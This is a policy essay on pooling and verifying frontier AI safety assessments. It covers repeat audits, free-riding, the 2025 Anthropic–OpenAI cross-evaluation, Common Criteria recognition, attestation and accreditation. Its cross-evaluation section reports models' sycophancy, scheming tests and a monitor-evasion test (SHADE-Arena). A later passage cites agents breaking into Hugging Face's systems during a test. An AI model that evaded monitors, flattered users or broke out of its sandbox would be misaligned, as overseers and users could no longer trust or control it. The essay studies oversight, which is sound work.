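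The body should draw the model for repeat assessment only after the first assessor has filed its result. A member whose model was drawn last year must stay in the draw, or it would know that its model would not be rechecked this year. The developer must keep an unaltered copy of the version the first team examined. A different team should carry out the repeat, which also gives the first assessor a reason to be thorough, since a careless report might be compared with a careful one.

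### Why members leave the paying to others

Even an affordable scheme can fail for lack of funds, because members can benefit from checks without helping to pay for them, which economists call free-riding. If an assessment shows that one developer's model is safe, its rivals learn that they need not cut corners to keep up, whether or not they contributed.

Suppose that each assessment costs $2 million and is worth $0.8 million to each of the five members. The group should buy it, because the total benefit is $4 million. But no member would buy it alone, since it would pay $2 million to receive $0.8 million. If all five contribute $2 million, they fund five assessments, and each comes out $2 million ahead. If one refuses and the others fund four, the refuser comes out $3.2 million ahead and the contributors only $1.2 million each. Every member does better by refusing, whatever the others do,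 and if all of them refuse, nothing gets checked.

A binding subscription solves this among the members, as long as they lose something by leaving. The body could refuse to recognise a non-payer's results, but it can't stop them from reading what it publishes about others. Customers, governments and developers who never joined would also benefit, which is one argument for some public funding.

Members can also free-ride by putting little effort into their assessments. Under rotation, a lab might send a junior team with a standard set of prompts and keep its best people on its own products. The scheme would appear to cost the same, but its miss rate would rise. Repeating assessments at random helps because it can reveal superficial assessments as well as dishonest developers.

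Paying for a good assessor also doesn't ensure that members will give it models to assess. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing before release, and describes this as a first for a major model. AISI is the closest thing frontier developers have had to a pooled team, and taxpayers cover its costs, so members have to be obliged to submit their models as well as pay the fee.

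In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out an early plan for organising this work through an international body of AI developers and outside evaluators. They criticised the existing arrangements partly for wasting effort. Of the six outside organisations they listed as known to evaluate frontier models in September 2023, three worked on deception by AI systems. Evaluators working with the leading labs appeared to concentrate entirely on extreme risks, neglecting other large-scale harms such as disruption to the financial system.

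This suggests dividing the work by subject as well as by company. One team could test every model for help with biological weapons while another tested them all for help with cyberattacks, so neither would need expertise in both. That would help because specialists are scarce, but each subject would then depend on one team, with the shared blind spots already described. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also argued that a central body would simplify communication. Ten organisations that all deal with each other directly need 45 relationships, whereas with a central body each needs one.

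### Rivals as assessors

Rival labs have two advantages as assessors. They already employ people who understand frontier models, and they have a commercial reason to look hard for faults. Nuclear operators also review one another's plants. The best evidence in AI comes from June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. Each company used the other's public developer API, and the models' owner relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered. The tests examined what the models were inclined to do in difficult simulated situations, but did not estimate how likely such situations were in real life. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o,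 GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, 27 August.

Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used a version of Claude as an automated investigator. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and a second copy of Claude scored the behaviour, usually without knowing which model had produced it. Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". The reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including for advice on planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

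OpenAI's findings about Claude were also mixed. The Claude models were very good at obeying their system instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3, but they were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. They declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke made-up answers, which avoided many errors but made them less useful. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour in tests for scheming.

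These results are informative about each model, but neither company thought they supported a precise ranking, mainly because each company's tools suited its own models. Anthropic ran most of its tests in software built for Claude, which described tools to the model in plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism for calling them. This almost certainly caused the clear tool errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of all transcripts. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded considerably more often. But Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.

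OpenAI's tests were biased in the opposite direction. In one of them, OpenAI replayed to Claude sequences of prompts that human testers had worked out to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude may have had other weaknesses that these prompts didn't test. An assessor who checks a rival with tools made for its own products can therefore make the rival look worse or better than it is, even without meaning to.

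The two companies drew somewhat different lessons about the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, wanted more standardised software for future rounds, and thought government institutes were especially useful for that purpose. Bowman and colleagues found that direct coordination took "substantial logistical investment". They expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing and thought publishing test materials would be easier to scale up. The logistical work they describe counts against pairwise checking among many labs. The exercise can't show how the work grows with membership, because with two members pairwise checking, rotation and pooling all need two assessments.

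It also left the rivals' incentives almost untested, because all the models were already on sale and no release depended on the outcome. If a bad result could have delayed GPT-5 by a month, Anthropic would have had a financial motive to find one, and OpenAI could have retaliated when its turn came. Two companies could also go easy on each other. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which is sensible but also lets each side bargain over the wording, though nothing suggests that they did. Rotation would make both retaliation and leniency harder, because two labs would usually not be assessing each other. Drawing the assignments at random and announcing them late would make both harder still.

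Elon Musk wants something closer to full pairwise checking. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that the leading AI companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety problems. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that he also wanted labs to review each other's models before release, with the government intervening only as a last resort. ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reports that at a Los Angeles conference in September, he argued that labs currently assess their own work and proposed that each company's safety-testing system examine every other company's models. The companies would be his own xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" of the main Chinese developers.

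With eight or nine companies, this design requires 56 or 72 pairings. At the invented price of $2 million each, they would cost $112 million or $144 million, compared with $16 million or $18 million if each company were assessed only once. Musk's version could be much cheaper, since he was describing automated tests that a lab can run repeatedly. But the 2025 exercise showed how easily such tests go wrong on an unfamiliar model, and somebody would have to adapt each test system to each rival's models. Automated tests would also miss anything that depends on internal records or interviews with staff.

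La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that Musk conceded peer review might be imperfect but said it would make finding problems far more likely. The error model supports him if the rivals' tests are different enough to fail in different ways. He also said his rivals had not agreed. Including Chinese companies would make agreement even harder. Washington used export controls in June to freeze two of Anthropic's models, so it would be unlikely to let foreign competitors test unreleased American ones.

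A smaller arrangement may happen sooner. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. Each would give the other API access and promise not to retain its data. The evidence is thin because the round-up gives no source for the news. If the report is right, the agreement would make testing like the 2025 exercise mandatory, although it would still cover products already on the market. The promise about data would protect secrets, but if it extends to test transcripts, it could make disputed findings hard to re-examine. Any such agreement between competitors also raises antitrust questions.

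### Joint testing by governments

Government institutes have tried another approach, in which several teams test the same model to compare their methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public testing bodies formed in November 2024, began with a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts when working from a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. Further exercises in 2025 covered safety across a wider range of languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Topics in the agent exercise included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

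The participants learned more about testing than about the models. Small differences in how teams set up a test could change the score, and people needed to check the automated graders' work. The exercises show that teams can cooperate on methods, but not whether rival developers would give a joint team access to unreleased systems. Llama's weights are public, so any institute could run the model without asking for access.

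A standards body could use the same format to replace the invented figures above with real ones. It could plant a known fault in a test model, have several teams examine the model separately, and count how many miss the fault. Repeating this with different faults would help estimate the miss rate and show whether the teams tend to miss the same faults. Without such data, members have no good way to decide how many checks a model needs.

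### Accepting another country's certificate

IT security has the longest experience of accepting outside checks. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), the other member countries accept that certificate without repeating the evaluation. The current arrangement replaced a May 2000 version in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's federal office for information security (BSI).

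The arrangement's official website, Common Criteria, lists 36 members in two classes. Eighteen issue certificates and accept those of others: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, South Korea, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. The other eighteen only accept certificates. They include Austria, Denmark, Finland, Israel, New Zealand, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. A country can therefore use other members' certificates without running its own certification body.

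Accepting members help to pay for the system indirectly, though they may look like free-riders. The testing laboratory atsec (2012) explained that wide recognition spreads the costs of the evaluator, developer and certifier across a larger market. When a product is evaluated outside the arrangement, the customer who demanded the certificate bears the whole cost. Each accepting country adds potential buyers for a certified product, which gives its maker more reason to pay for an evaluation. An AI standards body could copy this by letting governments, or companies that buy AI systems, join as accepting members. Their acceptance would make a good assessment more valuable to developers.

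Recognition has limits, which the members have narrowed. The Common Criteria grade the depth of an evaluation on seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1, a basic test of whether the product works as described, to EAL7, which requires formal proof about the design. Under the old arrangement, members recognised evaluations up to EAL4. At a meeting in Paris in September 2012, the committee that manages the arrangement agreed that groups of government agencies, vendors and laboratories would write shared requirements for each type of product, called collaborative protection profiles. Members would recognise a certificate that did not follow such a profile only up to EAL2.

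The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) cited the need for "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results" as the reason for the change. All the nations supported the shared profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit. The text of the vision, in the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement*, added that certified products should become more secure without severely affecting their price or availability, and that recognition should rest on the "achievable common level" of the profiles. The 2014 arrangement put the change into effect. A certificate based on a shared profile can now be recognised up to EAL4, and others only up to EAL2 (Common Criteria, *Certified Products*). A country can still issue a certificate at a higher level, but the other members need not give it any extra weight.

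The laboratory atsec gave a blunter account of the reasons. It inferred in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some nations no longer trusted other nations' certificates at the levels they used to accept. The company was not a neutral observer, since it sells evaluations and narrower recognition makes deep ones harder to sell. But its explanation fits the official one, because members would hardly have stressed comparable results if they had been satisfied that their evaluations were comparable.

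atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), by Helmut Kurth, blamed the lack of clear rules on the competence of laboratories and national bodies, and weak procedures for overseeing them. By August 2013 the official website listed 119 protection profiles, and Kurth found none among them that followed the new collaborative method. He had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on which security functions a product should have, but found it close to impossible to agree on how evaluators should check them. The two products that served as models had different customers, designs and development methods. When someone asked whether an evaluator could read the source code of an open-source product, one national body's first reaction was to refuse, because this would make evaluations less comparable.

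That reaction shows a difficulty that an AI standards body would also face. When assessors run a fixed set of prompts, they are likely to get similar results, so the body's members can accept each other's findings with little risk. Retraining a model, studying its internals and interviewing its engineers depend much more on skill and judgement, and one assessor may find something another misses. Mutual recognition therefore works best for shallow checks, although sharing deep ones would save the most. A body could follow the Common Criteria by recognising any accredited assessor's result on a standard test, and requiring agreed methods and closer supervision before it recognised a deeper audit.

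Supervision matters because developers can choose their assessor. Suppose four of five accredited firms miss a fault 10% of the time and the fifth misses it 50% of the time. A developer with something to hide will go to the fifth firm, and every member that accepts the result will then face a 50% miss rate instead of the 18% average. Assigning firms at random would bring the rate back to 18%. Having another firm repeat randomly chosen assessments would help to identify the weak firm.

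Recognition can also break down for legal reasons unrelated to quality. The EU introduced its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria at the start of 2025. FMV, the agency that houses Sweden's certification body, says national bodies in the EU may not issue new certificates under the international arrangement after 27 February 2026, and that private certifiers are to take over the work. Seven of the eighteen issuing countries belong to the EU. The arrangement had relied on governments to carry out or supervise certification, so its management committee had to create a procedure that lets private certifiers use the international mark.

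SAFA differs most from the Common Criteria arrangement in who does the recognising. The Common Criteria members are governments, many of which buy the products, so they suffer if they accept a worthless certificate. SAFA's members would be the companies whose models the assessors examine. Each would want its rivals to face a strict check but would benefit from an easy one itself, and a lenient assessor accepted by everyone could suit them all.

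## What can a neutral host and shared computing contribute?

One way to keep members from choosing a lenient assessor is to give the tests, and the staff who run them, to an organisation that no member controls. A neutral host is an organisation of this kind that holds the standard, its intellectual property and its procedures. A neutral accelerator also supplies staff, tests and computing so that members can check models together faster. The term "neutral accelerator" has no settled definition, and "accelerator" here does not mean an AI chip.

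The obvious legal form for a neutral host is a non-profit, because members cannot buy shares in it. With everything the host supplies, members no longer need to trust one party but must trust another instead.

| What the host supplies | What members no longer have to trust | What they have to trust instead |
|---|---|---|
| A legal home for patents and copyright | That each rival will go on licensing its contribution | The host's contracts, and whoever can amend them |
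| Shared staff | That a rival's team will examine them fairly | That the staff are not hoping for a job with one of the members |
| Shared test sets | That each developer chose a fair test for itself | The people who write and keep the questions |
| Secure computing | That developer and assessor will not copy each other's secrets | The chip's maker and the machine's operator |

None of this helps when a developer withholds a model or a bad internal result.

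### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June to write criteria for assessing AI systems. It named 13 initial members. Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply chips, platforms or models. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in their own industries. Nemko and Naaia test AI systems or help companies comply with the rules, and Armilla AI sells insurance for AI systems. Two of SAFA's three planners are on the list, but the third, Anthropic, is not.

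Appia is legally hosted by the Joint Development Foundation (JDF), a part of the Linux Foundation that gives groups writing specifications a corporate structure and support staff. This makes Appia a neutral host, but its launch announcement includes no commitment to provide the testing team or computing it would still need to become a neutral accelerator.

Appia's specifications have two layers. The Requirements and Guidance layer covers what an organisation has to do, and the Assessment Enablement layer covers how someone else can check whether it has done so. For a hiring tool, the first might require its maker to test for unequal treatment of different groups, while the second might specify which data and statistical measure to use and which records to keep. Appia builds on standards from ISO/IEC and other bodies. According to the French technology site Clubic, it also has a workstream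 for the EU's AI Act.

The Appia Foundation says in its FAQ that members write the specifications in working groups open to every member. General members shape the whole portfolio, and contributing members join particular workstreams. A Steering Committee will decide whether Appia develops or owns certification schemes. The specifications will be free to use, though some refer to ISO/IEC standards that readers may have to obtain separately. Neither the FAQ nor the launch announcement includes the voting rules or patent terms, which would show how much control the largest members have.

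Clubic objects that companies regulated by the AI Act are writing the criteria that others will use to judge them. The assessors and the insurer have interests too, since clearer criteria would bring them business. Appia plans an advisory board with members from universities, government and civil society, but advising gives them less influence than voting would. The JDF can guarantee that no member owns the forum where the criteria are written, but that doesn't make the criteria impartial.

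At launch, Appia had a white paper and was still drafting its specifications. Nemko Digital (2026), the AI arm of one founding member, announced that the detailed versions would follow in August. As of December, no report confirms that they have been published.

### One hiring tool, four companies

Appia's main promise is evidence reuse, which it calls "evidence pass-through". A supplier shows once that its component meets the criteria, and everyone who builds on the component relies on that result. If 200 companies build products on one language model and each would otherwise spend $50,000 on the same tests, reuse would cut the total from $10 million to $50,000. But a mistake in those tests would affect all 200 products.

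Clubic gives the example of a hiring tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to score job applicants, a contractor connects it to the employer's personnel systems, and the employer's staff choose the settings. Under Appia's design, each would provide evidence only about the part it controls. The model developer might share its general safety tests, and the second company would add tests of the scores. The contractor would show that the right data reaches the tool, and the employer would document its settings and explain who reviews rejections.

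All four could do this honestly and still produce a discriminatory system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Many American employers screen for discrimination with the "four-fifths rule". A process fails this rule if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The tool's maker tests it with a low cut-off, which 80% of the higher-scoring group and 74% of the other group pass. The ratio is 92%, so the tool meets the rule. An employer with many applicants then raises the cut-off until only 10% of the higher-scoring group pass. At that cut-off, 6.9% of the other group pass, so the ratio is 69% and the tool fails the rule with the same model.

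Responsibility for the fault is unclear, because the tool's maker did not choose the cut-off and the employer may be unable to see how the tool calculates its scores. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a policy group, starts its guidance on AI at work by distinguishing how much control model providers, developers, deployers and end users each have. That helps when a fault lies in one party's part of the system, but here it comes from combining two parts. Appia's FAQ leaves each party accountable for "its own role and use", which could let every party deny responsibility for the combination.

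Something similar may have happened with pymetrics, a hiring platform. Its vendor had published audits that combined results from many uses of the tool and showed no measurable bias. One of the researchers who studied the platform's real hiring data said in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that they had found a great deal of bias. DirectEmployers reports that more than a quarter of Black candidates' applications went to jobs where the algorithm's results met the definition of adverse impact, but stresses that this does not mean a quarter of those applicants suffered discrimination.

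Combining results can hide such a problem. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black candidates apply for each of two jobs. For one job, 50% of the white candidates and 35% of the Black candidates pass, a ratio of 70%. For the other, half of each group passes. Across both jobs, the pass rates are 50% and 42.5%, a ratio of 85%, so a combined audit would find nothing wrong. The Stanford researcher thought buyers tend to take an audit "at face value". Reusing evidence would encourage this unless each piece were labeled with the settings and people it covered.

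A scheme therefore has to make one party responsible for testing the assembled system. The employer is the natural choice because it has the real applicants and picks the cut-off, but it would need a contractual right to the scores and to the supplier's help. Even then, passing would not settle the legal question. Appia describes conformity as a technical result, which may or may not be enough under a given law.

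### Shared tests and secret questions

Evidence is easier to reuse if everyone uses the same test. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, develops shared benchmarks for AI. In Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), a record of a panel discussion, its executive director Rebecca Weiss described the two jobs of defining how to measure something and building the software that lets engineers use the method. A benchmark needs a taxonomy of what to look for, a set of questions and an evaluator to mark the answers. Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm added that open standards let smaller firms adopt common methods without developing their own.

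If a consortium like MLCommons publishes its test questions, developers can coach their models on them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 10% of harmful requests, and its developer trains it on 1,000 published questions until it fails only 1% of them. The model may be hardly any safer in ordinary use. In that case, it would still fail about 100 of 1,000 fresh questions of the same kind, and chance would rarely move that figure below 81 or above 119. A host that publishes a practice set and keeps a second set secret can compare the two scores, and a gap this wide would be strong evidence of coaching.

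Test questions are hard to keep secret because they have to be given to the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the questions may end up in the developer's logs, and the developer can train the next version on them. The host must either replace its questions after each round or use secure computing that hides them from the developer.

Secret questions also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. Suppose a model fails if more than 5% of its answers are marked dangerous, and the evaluator wrongly marks answers to 60 harmless questions out of the 1,000 as dangerous. A model that handled every question correctly would score 6% and fail, and its developer could not identify the faulty questions. The host could let independent reviewers read the set under a confidentiality agreement, and publish questions once it stops using them. Developers would still have to trust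 the reviewers for the current round. The host would also need to keep its members' employees from seeing the questions in use, which is awkward if they are the people best qualified to write them.

Someone still has to decide what score on a shared test is acceptable. Weiss said that people keep asking what is "good enough", and she wanted a broad group to answer. Different industries may tolerate different risks, so the organisation that keeps the test questions doesn't also have to set the pass mark.

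### How a chip vouches for software

A neutral accelerator that offers secure computing also has to show its members what its machines are running. Attestation does this with a signed statement from the hardware. In outline, it works like this:

1. When it makes the chip, the manufacturer builds in a secret key that ordinary software cannot read. It also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to one of its genuine chips.
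2. When a protected program starts, the chip takes a measurement, which is a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to that software gives a different fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the measurement with its secret key. It normally includes a fresh random number from whoever asked for the statement, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
4. The person checking uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the statement, and then compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the approved software.

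This could strengthen the identity link in the trust taxonomy. The assessor would record the fingerprint of the tested version, and members could later check that the machines serving customers report the same fingerprint.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for statements like these, designed mainly for AI agents. OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI in protected hardware, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it would provide neutral governance for the specification.

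*TRACE v0.1*, the PyPI page for the format's software library, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The record lists the model's name, a fingerprint of its weights, the AMD processor it ran on, the software measurement and a link to AMD's key server. It also contains fingerprints of the policy the agent had to follow and of the log of three calls to outside tools, along with a note that enforcement was on. A verifier adds its verdict, and a signing key binds the record's contents together. The first version is a developer preview that may change before version 1.0, and it supports protected computing on AMD and Intel processors and on Nvidia's H100.

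Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes three roles that TRACE takes from an existing internet standard. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier judges it and the relying party acts on the verdict. For the hiring tool, the attester might be the machine that scores applicants, the verifier a specialist firm and the relying party the employer. The magazine also reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the software library within ten weeks. That suggests interest, but it does not show how many companies use TRACE, because automated systems also download such libraries.

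OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, who has a product to sell, said that TRACE would let people control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". That claim is too broad. A valid record can show which software started, which policy was in force and that nobody has since altered the log, but not that the policy was wise or the actions harmless. In the hiring example, TRACE could confirm that the approved software used the employer's chosen cut-off, even though the result would fail the four-fifths rule.

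OPAQUE also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OPAQUE argued that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. This is true, and reliable records would help investigators. But if the sandbox's design was flawed, even a perfect record would only confirm that the sandbox had run as designed.

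A measurement taken at the start is also little evidence of what happens hours later. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review from an American non-profit research organisation, therefore separates three layers of evidence: the state of the hardware platform, the identity of the software image and its behaviour while running. Evidence of behaviour requires continuing checks of the operating system's core and the application. An agent's chip can measure only its own machine, so when the agent calls a model on another company's servers, evidence about the model's weights has to come from that company.

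Attestation moves trust to the chip maker. OPAQUE (2026) describes its evidence as resting on a key built into chips from Nvidia, AMD and others. If a maker's signing key leaked, or the maker misused it, false statements would look genuine. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification* quotes one of TRACE's backers welcoming a neutral home where "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". The Linux Foundation can keep one company from controlling the format, but chip makers will still control their own keys.

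This would be especially awkward for SAFA, because Google designs its own AI processors with Broadcom. If the attestation for a Google model came from one of those chips, rivals would be relying on the company under examination. Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to steal its keys or tamper with it, and large developers often control the machines their models run on. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the neutral host runs the hardware and the chip's maker has no stake in the result.

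### How a host loses its neutrality

A host can also be sold. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Much of the AI industry uses Hugging Face to share models whose weights are public, and by Nvidia's count it has more than 18 million users and 3 million models.

Hugging Face was never a neutral host in the strict sense, because it had shareholders who could sell. Its neutrality was a business policy, though one it had given up money to protect. In 2025 it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). About a year later it agreed to let Nvidia become its sole owner. Nvidia offered about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which Fortune puts at roughly $150 million. A price this high suggests that Nvidia mainly wants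 the platform's position in the industry, or expects very fast growth.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in the announcement that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and support rival chips and clouds. "NVIDIA compute will not be required", he wrote. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, spoke of running an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia, according to DW.

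Nvidia could keep this promise and still gain an advantage. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a suggestion by social media users that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. Nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips, but the default choice would favour them. Suspicion alone can also do damage. The newspaper expects chip rivals, who use the site to test and tune their products, to become less willing to rely on it.

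The Justice Department is asking similar questions. *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports from two unnamed sources that officials want to know whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and how it might use Hugging Face to harm rivals. The inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

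Huang resigned in November, and Colette Kress became interim chief executive. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Delangue said Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI regardless. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) repeated the assurance that the platform would stay independent and not favour Nvidia's hardware. The sale has not closed, so there is no record yet of how Nvidia behaves as owner. But Huang, who made the promise, has left, and his announcement named no outsider who could enforce it.

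The danger to a standards body would be greatest if it depended on one company for several services. Nvidia's announcement lists model evaluation among the areas it could improve at Hugging Face, and TRACE already accepts evidence from Nvidia's chips. A body that ran its tests on Hugging Face and verified them with those chips would depend on Nvidia for both the platform and the keys. A non-profit host has no shares for Nvidia to buy, but it could become similarly dependent on a member that supplied most of its computing and could threaten to withdraw it.

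## Who decides which assessors are qualified?

A neutral host can prevent any one member from controlling the tests, but someone still has to decide whose results the members will accept. If SAFA ran its planned auditor qualification system itself, the companies being audited would decide who is qualified to audit them. In many other industries, accreditation bodies make this decision.

### How the existing chain works

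Suppose a British laboratory wants customers to trust its safety tests on electric kettles. It applies to UKAS, the national accreditation body, which sends experts to read the laboratory's procedures, inspect its equipment and watch its staff carry out a test. If the experts are satisfied, UKAS accredits the laboratory for a listed set of tests, known as its scope, and returns periodically to check that it still meets the requirements. The laboratory may claim accreditation only for tests within that scope.

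Accreditation bodies from other countries send a team to examine the work of UKAS, which has no higher body to accredit it. Bodies that pass this kind of review sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, so an importer in Brazil can rely on the British kettle report. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) built such an arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) built one for certifiers. Because the accreditation bodies vouch for one another, a weakness they all share could go unnoticed.

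Four international standards govern this chain. ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies, which must be impartial and may not sell the services they accredit. The other three cover the assessors, and each leaves a gap when the test is T and the product is M, the frontier model from the earlier example.

- ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation under it would show that a laboratory can run T correctly and report the result properly. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, skill in applying a method does not show that the method supports the conclusion. If M recognises T and behaves well for that reason, a competent laboratory will carefully report a misleading score.
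- ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The certifier checks M against the requirements of a particular scheme, so the certificate can be no more demanding than the scheme. If SAFA set a lenient threshold, an impartial certifier would have to pass any model that met it.
- ISO/IEC 42006 is for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. A developer could earn such a certificate for a well-run process of reviewing dangerous models without any outsider having tested M.

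A customer who saw all these certificates would know that competent people had followed recognised procedures, but not whether M could help someone break into a power station.

### Open accreditation and approved lists

The term "open accreditation" has no settled definition. Here it means a system in which the accreditor publishes its criteria, considers any applicant who claims to meet them, makes its decisions public, lets applicants appeal against a refusal, keeps checking the assessors it has approved (surveillance), and can withdraw their status.

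Much of this is ordinary practice. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to handle appeals, monitor the assessors they accredit, and suspend or withdraw accreditation where necessary. An accreditation body need not belong to a government. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits American degree programmes in engineering and computing. It publishes its criteria, uses expert peer reviewers, reassesses programmes periodically and has a formal appeals procedure.

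The alternative is a list of assessors that the members approve. This is quick to set up, and it lets developers exclude firms they do not trust with their secrets. While so few firms can assess a frontier model, an open system and a members' list might contain the same names at first. The difference would appear after an unfavorable report. Suppose an assessor's report delays a member's product by two months, and the assessor is missing from the next year's list. Without published criteria or reasons, nobody outside could tell whether the members removed the firm for poor work or for causing the delay. Other firms on the list would notice and might word their own reports more gently.

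Under open accreditation, the members could still help write the criteria. They could not remove a firm for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, because the accreditor would have to identify a criterion the firm had failed and defend the decision on appeal.

### What DigiNotar's audits missed

The security certificates used by websites show both how little an audit can reveal and how public records can help. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate to confirm that it has connected to the bank and not an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In 2011 any trusted authority could issue a certificate for any website, even if the owner had not asked for one, so the whole system was only as secure as its least secure authority.

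DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public. The fraud became public in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys that genuine Google sites should use.

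The security firm Fox-IT found basic failures. Critical servers had no antivirus protection, some public-facing software was out of date, and a single weak password gave access to all the servers that issued certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt by the end of September. Its audits may have described its procedures accurately, but they gave outsiders no way to see which certificates it was issuing from day to day.

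Google engineers responded with a system called Certificate Transparency, which works roughly as follows:

1. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs, which anyone can read.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate. Chrome has required such promises for all new publicly trusted certificates since 2018, and rejects certificates that lack them.
3. The log combines its entries into a single short fingerprint. If its operator later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches, and people who kept the earlier one can prove it.
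4. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

The third step uses a Merkle tree, in which the log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. The number of rounds of pairing grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, so the log can prove that it contains a particular certificate among a billion by supplying about 30 fingerprints.

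In 2015 Google found in the logs that a subsidiary of Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec said this was a test, but further searches found many more improper certificates, and Chrome eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates as well. The logs did not prevent the mistake, but Google could use them to detect it without access to Symantec's offices.

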